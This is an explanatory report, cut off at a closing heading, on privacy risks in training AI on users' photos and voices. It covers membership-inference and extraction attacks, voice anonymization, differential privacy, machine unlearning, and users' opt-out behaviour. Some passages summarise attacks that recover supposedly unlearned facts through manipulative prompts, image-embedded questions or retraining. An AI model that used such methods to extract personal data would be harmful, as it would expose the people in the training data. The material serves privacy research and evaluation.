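Many developers now train speech models on audio alone before training them on transcripts. Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, tested whether names leak from this audio-only stage. They then trained such a model to transcribe speech, using transcripts without any titled names, so any correct name had to come from audio the model had received without a transcript. When they replaced the name in each recording with noise, trying five noises per recording,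 they recovered the right name for about 1.5% of the training recordings and for none of the new ones. When they used silence instead and discarded the least promising answers, about 8% of the remaining names were correct.

### Training text that appears without an attack

Researchers have since looked for faster tests. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) detected memorization in large speech recognition models by using sped-up speech. A model learns little about speech at that speed from ordinary training, so an accurate transcript suggests that it has memorized the example.

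Models sometimes output training text even when nobody is trying to extract it. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper 301,317 clips without speech, such as animal sounds, machinery and silence. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Others were subtitle credits, including one that named an individual transcriber. The researchers trace these phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts.

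Whisper's "thanks for watching" resembles the heavily duplicated pictures that image generators reproduced, because people say the phrase at the end of many videos. It does not suggest that Whisper would write out a question one person asked once. Not all invented text is memorized, either. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contain unsupported content, which may match nothing in the training data.

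A more targeted leak can occur when a company adapts a recogniser to its own vocabulary, either by giving it a list of terms or by fine-tuning it. In an example from *When Helpful Context Leaks* (2026), someone says "Texas" and the recogniser writes "Nexus", the name of a confidential project. The name came from the list, not from training, but fine-tuning on private terms creates a similar risk. A malicious user could say similar-sounding words to find out which terms a recogniser favours.

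### Testing for a person instead of a recording

Speaker-level membership inference tests whether a developer trained on any recording of a given person. *The Audio Auditor* (2019) proposed an early version for voice services. *SLMIA-SR* (2023) points out that the clips used for the test need not be among those the developer used. This suits someone like Mara, who has no copy of the recordings the company kept but can easily make new ones.

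Having many clips of a person helps because the voice stays much the same while the words, the room and the speaker's mood vary. Suppose a clip from someone in the training data scores, on average, 0.3 standard deviations higher than a clip from someone who isn't. The first clip will outscore the second only 58% of the time. Averaging 25 independent clips per person cuts the random variation to a fifth, which widens the gap to 1.5 standard deviations and raises the figure to 86%. The real gain is smaller because clips of one person share quirks that averaging does not remove.

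*Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that identifies speakers whose voices were used to train a speech generator. The attack gives the generator a clip and its transcript and asks it to speak the same words in the same voice. Speaker-verification software then compares the result with the original, because a generator should imitate voices from its training data more closely. With one clip, the attack had an AUC of about 0.87 and identified 47% of the training speakers at a false positive rate of 1%. It identified 82% with three clips and about 95% with seven to nine.

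This is far better than any fair test on photos, but it is still not proof in an individual case. If a company had trained on the voices of 10,000 people out of a million, about half of the people flagged at the 95% level would be false positives. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each generator on 3,000 or 5,000 recordings from fewer than 50 people, which gave the generator dozens of recordings of a typical voice. A model trained on a few commands from each of millions of customers would probably retain much less about any one of them.

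Results for speech recognisers are weaker, as expected of models that learn to write the same words whoever is speaking. In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Shah, Szurley and colleagues (2021) reached precision and recall of just over 60%. When they trained a recogniser with strong measures against overfitting, the attack's overall accuracy fell to 52%, close to guessing. Yet for 25.3% of speakers, more than three quarters of the attack's positive answers were still right. Some speakers would pass that threshold by chance, but some voices may be more exposed than others, as some photos are.

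A model can also reveal someone's traits even if no one identifies the speaker. In federated learning, each phone trains the model on its own recordings and shares only the resulting model changes. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (2025) still inferred age, accent, emotion and dysarthria (a speech disorder) better than chance.

### Audio language models

*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports the same flaw in audio tests that others had found in tests with photos. On one standard speech collection, an attack on a model scored an AUC of 0.938, but a simple classifier that never used the model scored 0.998 using only acoustic differences between the training recordings and the others. On two collections without such differences, the attacks scored between 0.489 and 0.524, close to the 0.5 expected from random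 guessing.

Dong and colleagues also replaced the original voices with synthetic ones speaking the same words, and the remaining signal vanished. They conclude that models memorize a particular voice together with the words spoken. This fits the noise-masking results, but their evidence is weak. In the speech collection with the clearest signal, the classifier had still scored up to 0.667 without the model, and a synthetic voice removes the recording conditions that made this possible. The best-matched speech collection had hardly any signal even before the voices were replaced.

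*AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) later avoided the problem by controlling the training. The researchers collected 1,285 recordings from videos published in 2026 and fine-tuned three older models on a random half. Their attack prompts the model to generate and answer questions about a recording, then measures its confidence in the answers. It scored at most 0.60. When the researchers used the actual questions and answers from training, the score rose to about 0.82 on the two models they tested. The owner of a recording rarely knows that text, so a failed outside test is weak evidence of how much a model has retained.

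### Reproducing a recording and cloning a voice

Cai and colleagues also tested whether they could tell if an individual recording had been used in training. Given a recording and its transcript, a speech generator reproduced details such as the pitch contour and pauses more faithfully if it had trained on them. The attack based on this difference had an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90 across three generators, and it still worked when the recordings not used in training came from the same speakers. Long recordings with few silences were easier to detect.

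In one speech generator, fine-tuning only the part that produces the sound made speakers almost perfectly detectable, while detecting individual recordings depended more on the part that predicts the sequence of speech. A developer who protects only one part could therefore leave the other exposed.

None of these experiments recovers an unknown recording, because the attacker has to supply the recording first. The closest result to extraction comes from models that generate short audio clips from captions. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) reports that these models reproduce training material, mainly because of repeated clips and very detailed prompts. Customers' voice commands are a different kind of material, and no experiment here extracted a voice command from a commercial assistant.

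A model can clone a voice without having memorized anything about the speaker. Some generators can imitate a stranger from three seconds of audio, according to *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026). A convincing imitation of Mara would therefore not show that a company had trained on her voice. Opting out of training would not prevent an imitation either, because someone could make one from her voicemail greeting.

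Training on a person's voice still makes some difference. Lertpetchpun and colleagues modified a speech generator to stop imitating chosen people, and found that voices from its training data were harder to suppress than others. They also point out that a model can still imitate a person from a new sample, even if that person's recordings are removed from the training data. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, instead block a voice while the model is generating speech, and report that this works whether or not the voice was in the training data. To use this protection, Mara would presumably have to give the service a sample of her voice.

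### What a change of pitch hides

Meta alters the pitch of recordings from its glasses before staff listen to them. Pitch shifting raises or lowers the voice but largely preserves rhythm and speaking style, according to *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025). The size of the shift affects both how well the method hides the speaker and how natural the recording sounds. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) warns that a malicious user could easily reverse a pitch shift and reconstruct the original speech.

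None of these studies tested Meta's own method or reported an identification rate for pitch shifting alone, but results for stronger methods indicate what Meta's method probably leaves exposed. Researchers report an equal error rate, which is the attacker's error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%, so a rate closer to 50% means better protection.

*Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (2025) describes a system that replaces the voice and changes its pitch and energy but keeps the original timing. The strongest attacker still had an error rate of only 27 to 28% in recognizing speakers. Software can also compare traits inferred from a voice. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026), profiles of these traits built from disguised speech sometimes identified people as accurately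 as profiles built from the original speech.

Replacing every sound in a recording does not solve the problem either. One method transcribes the recording and has a synthetic voice read the text. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation of Speaker Anonymization* (2026) reports that this gave almost perfect protection by the usual test, with an attacker's error rate of 48.2%. A larger attack model reduced the rate to 34.8%, apparently by recognising people from their vocabulary. The speakers were reading audiobooks, so the model may have been recognising the books.

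Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, tested whether word choice and phrasing alone can help to identify speakers after a synthetic voice has replaced the original. To rule out topic as the explanation, they compared telephone conversations by the same person on different topics with conversations by different people on the same topic. Word choice and phrasing still helped to identify speakers, and helped more as the number of utterances grew.

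These attackers were programs that had other samples of each person's speech, whereas Meta's reviewers are people listening to clips. A reviewer who doesn't know Mara probably wouldn't recognise her even without the pitch change, though the change may help disguise her from one who does. But if her husband gives his name and account number on the phone, the reviewer will hear both even with the pitch changed. The change also doesn't limit what a model retains if the company trains on the original recording.

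Aggazzotti and colleagues reduced the attack's success to roughly chance by also having a language model paraphrase the words. Paraphrasing would make the recordings much less useful to Meta, which says it wants them in order to learn how people with different accents and dialects speak.

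## How well the promised safeguards work

Paraphrasing a recording hides the speaker but also removes much of what the company wanted to learn from it. Most safeguards involve a similar trade-off between privacy and usefulness, and researchers have measured both for several safeguards that companies cite or could adopt.

### Faces and bodies in pictures

Google says it uses filters designed to remove a broad range of identifying information before it trains on search history, but its help page gives no miss rate. Meta has not published a miss rate for its blurring. Even a low rate would leave many faces visible in a large set of images. If a company trained on 10 million images with two faces each, a 1% miss rate would leave 200,000 faces visible, and a 0.1% rate would leave 20,000.

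Blurring every face would not make everyone anonymous. *MIRAGE* (2026), which describes a smart-glasses system for masking bystanders, notes that software can recognise people by their clothing, build and posture, and in video by the way they walk. In *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024), a program that compared whole bodies identified people better than face recognition did. But *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) found that obscuring faces made four body-recognition programs less accurate.

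*Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) measured how often an attacker could still match people after anonymization. The attacker used 1,400 original photos to search for the same people among 5,332 anonymized ones. After blurring, the top match was the right person 9.4% of the time, but the blur badly damaged the pictures. The paper's own method, which preserves the pose and the scene, reduced correct matches by 73%, a smaller reduction than blurring achieved.

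These figures may be too favourable because the attacker's software was trained only on unaltered photos. *MIRAGE* warns that such tests can greatly underestimate the risk, since a real attacker could train on anonymized photos. *Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) sets out a harder video test, in which the attacker must match a person from the first 40% of a clip to the last 40%. One of its attackers ignores clothing and relies on body shape, hair and face. Meta could run tests like these on footage from its glasses and publish the results.

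Removing people altogether would still leave Mara's bank letter and pharmacy label, and software has the most trouble finding small objects like these. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to privacy-preserving data, adds that a photo of a kitchen can reveal private information about a home even if every face is blurred.

### Replacing a voice

The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a research competition to disguise speakers' voices while preserving their words and, since 2024, their emotions. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), the standard attacker had an equal error rate of 4.6% on undisguised speech; a rate of 50% would mean perfect protection. Only six of the systems that teams submitted in 2024 raised this rate to 40% or more.

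The best system scored 49.5% by transcribing each recording and having a synthetic voice read the transcript. Speech recognition software made errors in 3.75% of words in the synthetic recordings, up from 1.85% in the originals. Software that identified the speaker's emotion 71% of the time in the originals did so only 30.6% of the time in the synthetic versions, where guessing among the four emotions would give 25%. This might not matter to a company that wants only the words, but it would matter to a company that wants to learn how people speak.

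Protection also fell when other researchers attacked the systems. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), teams attacked seven of them. The strongest attacks reduced the error rates by 25 to 44%, though the best systems still kept error rates above 25%. *LiveAnon* (2026) explains that scores from the 2026 challenge are not comparable with those from 2024 because the newer challenge uses a stronger attacker. A company that cites an old score may therefore be overstating its protection.

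Some people can also remain easy to identify even when the average result is good. One system in the 2024 challenge had an error rate of 34% for women but only 20% for men. The tests used clear recordings of one person reading English aloud, and the methods do not yet work directly on overlapping speech. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would protect Mara's recording, in which her husband is talking on the phone behind her.

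### Removing duplicates and limiting repeated passes

Image generators mostly reproduce pictures that appear many times in their training data, so removing duplicates is an obvious precaution. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images. They removed 5,275 similar images, retrained their model and generated about a million pictures. The number of training images it reproduced fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986.

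*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, reports a much larger effect. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of apparently memorized images to a fifth. But the test used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, where removing duplicates could help most.

Comparisons between finished products are less reliable. Stable Diffusion 2.1 memorizes less than version 1.4, and many people credit the removal of duplicates. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) argues that a change in how the software fills out short captions also helped, probably by accident.

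No number of copies of an image in the training data is clearly safe from memorization. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) planted images in CIFAR-10, with 2 to 800 copies of each. A measure of how strongly the model memorized an image perfectly separated images with at least eight copies from those with one. Carlini and colleagues planted images of random noise, and some reached the highest possible memorization score after two insertions.

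Near-copies also contribute to memorization. *Merlin* (2026) summarizes research on text in which removing exact duplicates reduced word-for-word memorization about tenfold, but inexact duplicates contributed about 0.8 times as much as exact ones. If Mara took three photos of the bottle, deleting identical files would leave all three.

Removing duplicates doesn't protect a photo that appears only once. Limiting the number of training passes could help, because each pass shows the model the photo again. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) suggests that longer training can have much the same effect as duplication, but stopping early can make the model worse. *MultiMem* found that, for models that match images with text, regrouping the examples during training reduced memorization and also improved performance. This worked better than removing the most memorized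 examples.

### What differential privacy promises

None of these measures guarantees anything about a particular photo. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and S any set of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

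Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller value means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and developers often set it below one divided by the number of records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* calls an ε below 10 reasonable and an ε below 1 strong.

If ε is 2, and leaving δ aside, any given result of training is at most about 7.4 (e^2) times as likely with Mara's photo in the data as without it, and vice versa. If an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that the company trained on her photo, even a perfect attack on the model could raise that to only about 7%. If the investigator started at 50%, the limit would be about 88%. So ε = 2 makes it hard to pick out one photo among many, but an investigator could still learn something about a photo they already suspected was used.

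Developers usually achieve this during training by capping how much each example can change the model's weights, adding up the changes from a large batch and then adding random noise scaled to the cap. Thousands of photos of medicine bottles change the weights in similar ways, so the model can still learn what they have in common, but the noise hides the effect of an address that appears on only one letter.

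### What the noise costs

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the model scored 39.1 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 61.0 for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 11.2, compared with 39.8. Google says the model is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap may be due to VaultGemma's training recipe, which was older than Gemma 3's.

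In return, Google detected no memorization when it gave the model the beginnings of passages from about a million training samples. The model never reproduced the rest of a passage exactly or almost exactly, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison sometimes did.

VaultGemma was trained only on text, and differential privacy has been harder to apply to images. When Carlini and colleagues tried it on an image generator in 2023, training failed even with a privacy guarantee as weak as ε of about 50. *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (2026) reports that the added noise still often degrades generated images, especially those of faces.

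Models that interpret pictures seem to perform better under privacy protection. *Bodhi VLM* (2026) summarises two such models trained at ε = 8. The earlier one classified 55.7% of pictures correctly on the standard ImageNet test, and its successor 65.8%. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) describes a method that does not change the model's weights. It condenses hundreds of worked examples into a compact signal that steers the model, and adds noise to that signal once. On VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photos, the model scored 50% at ε = 1. It scored 55% without privacy protection and 35% without the examples, so the protected version kept three quarters of the benefit from the examples.

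A developer can also reduce the performance lost to private training by starting with a model already trained on similar data. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), a chest X-ray model trained from scratch at ε ≤ 1 scored 51.8 on one collection, compared with 76.5 without privacy. A model first trained on other chest X-rays scored 83.5 at the same ε. However, the privacy guarantee then covers only the data used in the later stage of training. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because it may have memorized personal details in the first stage.

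The guarantee also depends on correct implementation. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes DPGEN, an image method that its developers presented as differentially private. Other researchers later showed that the trained model was not.

### Whose data the guarantee covers

The "record" in the definition can be one photo, everything from one account, or something else. In VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. In the worst case, ε grows in proportion to the number of copies, so it would be 14 for seven copies, and e^14 is more than a million. Google's test suggests that the actual risk is much lower, but the formal guarantee for someone named in such a document is very weak.

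Most research on images studies how to protect one photo at a time. Someone who uploads hundreds of pictures of the same kitchen needs protection for the whole account, which developers call user-level privacy. This would cover everything Mara uploads, but her son's grandparents and his friends' parents photograph him too. If each account has protection at ε = 1 and he appears in five of them, his own ε could be as high as 5, which corresponds to a factor of 148. If 100 people wearing smart glasses have filmed a tram driver, the limit for the driver would rule out almost nothing.

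To protect a person instead of an account, the company would have to know which photos show that person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that this may be impossible in practice, or may require face recognition, which raises its own privacy problems. To protect bystanders this way, a company might have to make faceprints of them.

Disguising the voices in recordings protects speakers better when the company keeps track of who is speaking. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) describes software that replaces each voice with that of a randomly chosen donor. If the software picks a new donor for every clip, it doesn't need to know who is speaking. But it tends to choose donors who sound like the speaker, so one person's clips end up with the same few voices, and an attacker can link them with an error rate of about 26%. If the software uses one donor for all of a speaker's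 clips, the attacker does little better than guessing, but the company has to label every clip with its speaker.

### What remains after an opt-out

After a person turns off a training setting, their data can remain in the account's saved history, the company's training sets and the weights of trained models.

Google disconnects the copies it uses for training from the user's account. This helps protect Mara from a curious reviewer, but a company that has destroyed the link may be unable to find her photo when she asks to have it removed.

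Researchers are developing machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain information. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch. In *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), Gu, Zeng and colleagues taught two models private facts about invented people, then tried to remove some of those facts using six methods.

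One method simply pushed the model away from its old answers. It removed the facts, but the coherence of the model's answers fell from 9.3 to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. The researchers then attacked the models treated with the other methods, using manipulative prompts, questions written inside images, and repeated requests for the same answer. The table gives the average success of these attacks and each model's average score on two general tests of image understanding.

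| Method | What it teaches the model | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.9% | 46.5 |
| SMFA | To refuse, while filtering out harmful changes to the weights | 47.2% | 38.8 |
| UNDIAL | To give private words a lower probability | 36.5% | 42.3 |
| ASU | To imitate a copy of itself with weakened associations | 25.9% | 38.3 |
| FPD | To imitate a copy of itself with the activity linked to private facts switched off | 10.1% | 39.8 |
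| IDK | To refuse | 8.8% | 35.1 |

FPD, Gu and colleagues' own method, strikes the best balance in their test. Repeated requests still recovered the forgotten fact for 16% of questions, and the model lost about a seventh of its general ability.

Other attacks are more successful. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, 2025) found that attacks combining pictures and text recovered deleted facts 45.5% of the time, more often than attacks using either alone. The best defence reduced this to 15.7%. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that after standard unlearning, models still revealed supposedly forgotten information in the reasoning steps before their answers. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing information in one language generally does not remove it in others.

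An attacker who can retrain the model has another way to recover erased information. *POPS* (2026) used additional training to bring it back in models treated with several unlearning methods. Anyone can do this to a model whose weights are public, but not through a chat window. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, found that forgotten knowledge can also return without an attacker, after ordinary training on other data. It concludes that existing methods tend to hide information rather than erase it.

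### Ways to collect less

Photos are safest when they never leave the phone. Some Echo speakers had a text-only option, since discontinued, that sent Amazon the words people spoke without the audio of their voices.

A research system in *Safeguarding Privacy in Edge Speech Understanding with Tiny Foundation Models* (2025) goes further by covering names with noise before the recording leaves the device. If the noise starts too late or ends too early, the name can remain audible. Powerful speech recognisers can also predict a covered word from the rest of the sentence, much as they did in the noise-masking attacks.

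Google has trained language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, by combining federated learning, which leaves the raw data on each phone, with differential privacy, according to a paper listed in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). The approach can therefore work in a widely used product, but predicting typed words is much simpler than answering questions about photos. Federated learning also prevents the company from looking at the data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* points out that developers then cannot have people label sensitive examples or check them for errors. Meta's contractors in Nairobi did that kind of labelling, so federated learning could not simply replace their work.

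Synthetic data avoids this problem because people can inspect and label artificial pictures freely. But a generator trained on users' photos may reproduce some of them, and Carlini and colleagues caution that synthetic data does not provide privacy "for free". Adding differential privacy to the generator addresses this but reduces quality. *How to DP-fy Your Data* mentions a national release of sensitive medical data produced this way, but that release consisted of tables, and the guide describes the technique as still at an early stage for images and text.

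Companies can also ask for volunteers, as Apple does for Siri recordings, or pay people, as iRobot did for its test vacuum cleaners. The leak of iRobot's pictures showed that these people need the same protection from reviewers as everyone else. Paid contributors can stage scenes with invented names and letters to avoid exposing anyone's real bank details. But staged pictures may lack the bad lighting, clutter and odd angles of real ones. A company could measure the effect by training one model on staged or volunteered pictures and another on ordinary uploads, then comparing their mistakes on photos from people who agreed to the test.

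## What users know, what they want and how often they opt out

A company that trains AI only on data from users who opt in needs enough of them to agree. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts and photos in May 2025 without asking their permission. The privacy group noyb, which had demanded that Meta stop, commissioned a survey to find out whether users would have agreed.

### The survey of German Meta users

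The Gallup Institute surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and noyb (2025) published the results in August. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women). With a sample of this size, the overall figure could be off by a point or two by chance.

About 73% had heard of Meta's plans, but only 40% of Instagram users recalled Meta's in-app notification and 39% of Facebook users recalled its email. Recall rose with age, from 21% of people aged 16 to 30 to 48% of those over 60. Roughly a quarter of users or more must therefore have learned of the plans elsewhere, for instance from the news. noyb infers that a company with less press coverage would reach even fewer people, which seems likely.

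In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta called its approach more transparent than that of many competitors. Meyer reported for The Register that Meta responded to the survey by saying it had notified everyone using Facebook and Instagram in the EU again that year. The Irish regulator's statement on Meta AI also refers to specific notifications to all users in 2024 and 2025. The survey measured what people remembered, not what Meta sent, so it does not contradict this. Some users may have read the email in April, decided they did not mind and forgotten it by the summer. The survey counts them with people who never opened the message, although they would have made an informed choice.

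noyb had a stake in the result. It was considering a class action, and its announcement calculates that damages of €500 for each of Meta's 274 million EU users would come to about €137 billion. Meta's legal basis depends partly on what users could reasonably expect, so evidence that they were unaware or opposed helps noyb's case. This is not a reason to dismiss the survey, since a polling institute carried it out and the 73% who had heard of the plans are more useful to Meta than to noyb. But a sponsor decides what to ask and what to emphasise.

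Wanting the training is a demanding test, because people can dislike it and still tolerate it in exchange for a free service. The text of noyb's announcement does not separate people who would refuse from people who do not care. Whether people want the training does not settle the legal question, because someone can fully expect a company to do something they dislike. noyb also applies German results to the whole EU, and it equates 27% of 274 million people with 68.5 million, when the correct figure is 74 million.

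The survey is good evidence that few German users were keen to take part, but weak evidence that the other 93% would have opted out. If 7% of Meta's EU users agreed to take part, the company would have about 19 million volunteers, which supports noyb's earlier argument that a willing minority would provide enough data. However, users in other EU countries may feel differently, and the volunteers would include more men than women.

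### Privacy companies' surveys and step counts

In March 2026 Usercentrics, a Munich company that sells consent management tools, surveyed 11,000 consumers in seven markets. Roughly one in four said they had cancelled a subscription, switched provider or cut their spending because of how a company used their data for AI, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram AI tagging tool*. In the same survey, 52% said they would pay more, on average about 7%, for products from companies they trusted with their data.

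These figures are self-reported, and in the first, someone who bought slightly less from a shop counts the same as someone who closed an account. Usercentrics also benefits if businesses believe customers punish careless use of data. Purchase and cancellation records would be much better evidence.

In a study published in May 2026, researchers at the security company Surfshark installed the apps of ten popular social networks and counted every click, toggle and piece of information needed to opt out of AI training. Eight of the ten had training on by default. Opting out took three to five actions on Snapchat, LinkedIn, X and Pinterest, eight each on Facebook and Instagram, and 19 on TikTok, where users had to choose a legal basis for their objection and write a justification. Surfshark found no way to opt out on Reddit. Discord says it does not train on user data, and Surfshark could not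 establish what the video app Kwai does.

Surfshark also has products to sell to worried users, but anyone with the same apps can repeat the count. The count may understate the effort, because it measures the route for someone who already knows it. An ordinary user first has to learn that the setting exists, guess which menu contains it and recognise its name. On LinkedIn, for example, it is under data privacy, in a submenu about improving generative AI.

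PPC Land reports that Meta had agreed to cut the number of clicks needed to object from eight to three, but Surfshark later counted eight actions. The two counts may have started from different screens, or Surfshark may have counted details that the user has to type. A published opt-out rate would be easier to interpret if the company also described the exact route users had to take.

### Published opt-out rates

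The best-known figure comes from Amazon. When it withdrew the Echo option that sent only text to its servers, it said that less than 0.03% of customers used the option, according to SecurityWeek.

Most customers could not have used the option, however. It worked on only three Echo models, and SecurityWeek adds that owners had to be in the United States and use the device in English. Amazon gave its figure as a percentage of "customers", without defining the term in the reported statement. If one customer in 20 was eligible, the rate among people with a choice could have been as high as 0.6%. If one in 100 was eligible, it could have been as high as 3%, which is still low but a hundred times Amazon's figure.

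Uptake of the option was also a poor measure of objections to AI training. The option stopped audio from leaving the device, while a separate setting told Amazon not to save recordings. Someone who chose only the second would not count towards the 0.03%. That setting also disabled speaker recognition, and with it many of Alexa's personal features, according to an expert's commentary from WashU. The expert, Iqbal, considered the lack of transparency the basic problem and said it led to a lack of trust.

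Meta's case would be a far better test, because it involved millions of people and a form made specifically for objecting to AI training. Meta does not seem to have published how many objections it received. It had to report to the DPC in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked, so the regulator may have the number.

The right denominator for an opt-out rate would be adult users in the EU, since Meta said it would train only on adults' posts. According to Datenschutz Hamburg, the city's data protection authority, users had to fill in separate forms for Facebook and Instagram, so counting forms would overstate the number of people who objected. Meta would also need to say how many people opened its notice, because a rate based on everyone it emailed would count those who never opened it as having chosen not to opt out.

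The opt-out rate had to be zero in some countries because users there had no way to opt out. In *Facebook and Instagram are using your posts to train generative AI*, Gelling (2024) reported for the consumer group Consumer NZ that Meta offered New Zealanders no way to opt out in June 2024 and had barely alerted them to the training. A worldwide opt-out rate that included New Zealand would count these users as having chosen not to opt out.

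### Leaving, withholding content and protesting

Some people respond by leaving the service, which opt-out statistics don't count. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, published new terms on 26 October 2026 that let the company and its partners train AI on what sellers upload. The Straits Times' *Many Etsy sellers close up shop over site's new AI policy* (2026) reported in November that many longtime shop owners said they had left. One was Aaron Millard, a Canadian greeting card artist who deleted a shop with 11,200 sales just before Christmas, according to *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out* (Sataua, 2026). The stationery firm Cognitive Surplus closed its shop after 13 years and 67,000 sales.

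These sellers gave up income, which makes their objection more convincing than a survey answer. But neither report says how many sellers left, and even 5,800 would have been only 0.1% of the 5.8 million active sellers Etsy had in the third quarter. Sellers who depend on Etsy may object just as strongly but stay because they cannot afford to leave. Etsy's 6.5% growth in active sellers does not reflect the protest, because the quarter ended before the new terms appeared.

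Etsy rewrote the clause on 23 November. It promised not to train models designed to copy sellers' products, but it kept the right to train for other purposes, such as search and fraud detection. Morton (2026) points out in *Etsy Revises AI Training Terms Following Seller Backlash* that the new version also dropped an earlier reference to sellers' opt-out rights, and that Etsy had still not identified a way for US sellers to refuse. Closing a shop doesn't fully solve the problem either, because Etsy's licence to use the content is perpetual and irrevocable.

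In May 2026 the photographer Simon Migaj drew attention to a clause in the photo app VSCO's terms that let the company train AI on members' photos. VSCO's chief executive, Eric Wittman, said that it never trained on paying subscribers' content but might use free members' public photos, according to PetaPixel's *VSCO Terms of Use Explained* (2026). Free members who objected could pay or stop posting publicly. On 10 November VSCO changed its terms to say that it does not and will not train generative AI or machine learning models on members' photos, according to gen-ai.news' *VSCO Updates Its Policy to Explicitly State It Won't Train AI* (2026). The promise is surprisingly broad, since Wittman had said in May that the app used machine learning developed with free members' images to recommend similar pictures. It is unclear what happened to the models VSCO had already trained.

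In July 2025, the file-sharing service WeTransfer replaced a clause about machine learning within days, after a backlash described in PetaPixel's *WeTransfer Changes Policy After Concern It Could Train AI on User’s Photos* (2025). Many users send confidential work through the service, and some threatened a boycott. The new clause omits AI but still lets WeTransfer use content for "developing, and improving the Service", as quoted in Digital Camera World's *Is WeTransfer using your photos to train AI?* Taken alone, those words do not rule out training. Adobe went further after a similar protest in 2024, and its terms now state that it does not train Firefly, its image generator, on customers' content, according to Adobe's *commitments to creators*.

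Meta backed down the fastest. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, an image generator that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness in a picture. Privacy advocates and a Hollywood union objected, and Meta withdrew the feature after three days, saying it had "missed the mark", according to Euronext's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) presented the dispute as a choice between letting people opt out and asking them first.

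People may have reacted quickly because the feature generated images from their photos rather than training on them. They could easily imagine a stranger making a fake photo of them. Training happens out of sight, and Meta took seven months after the Swedish investigation to let wearers of its glasses opt out of training on pictures.

These protests suggest that people object most when a company uses work they sell or lets others use their faces. But they are poor evidence that people care less about a kitchen photo or a voice command. Unlike Mara, photographers and actors have professional reasons to read terms of use and audiences who hear their complaints.

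Shops have also reacted, though mainly to secret filming rather than AI training. The online retailer Wehkamp joined the optician Hans Anders in halting sales of Meta's glasses after a Dutch newspaper described strangers secretly filming people, especially women (Constantin, 2026, *Hans Anders pulls Meta’s Ray-Ban glasses from Dutch and Belgian stores*). CNA's *Dutch eyewear chain Hans Anders halts sale of Meta glasses* (2026) called Hans Anders's decision one of the first such moves by a retailer. Meta replied that the glasses remained very popular. In July, *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) reported that some owners had already changed their habits.

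### Why people leave training on

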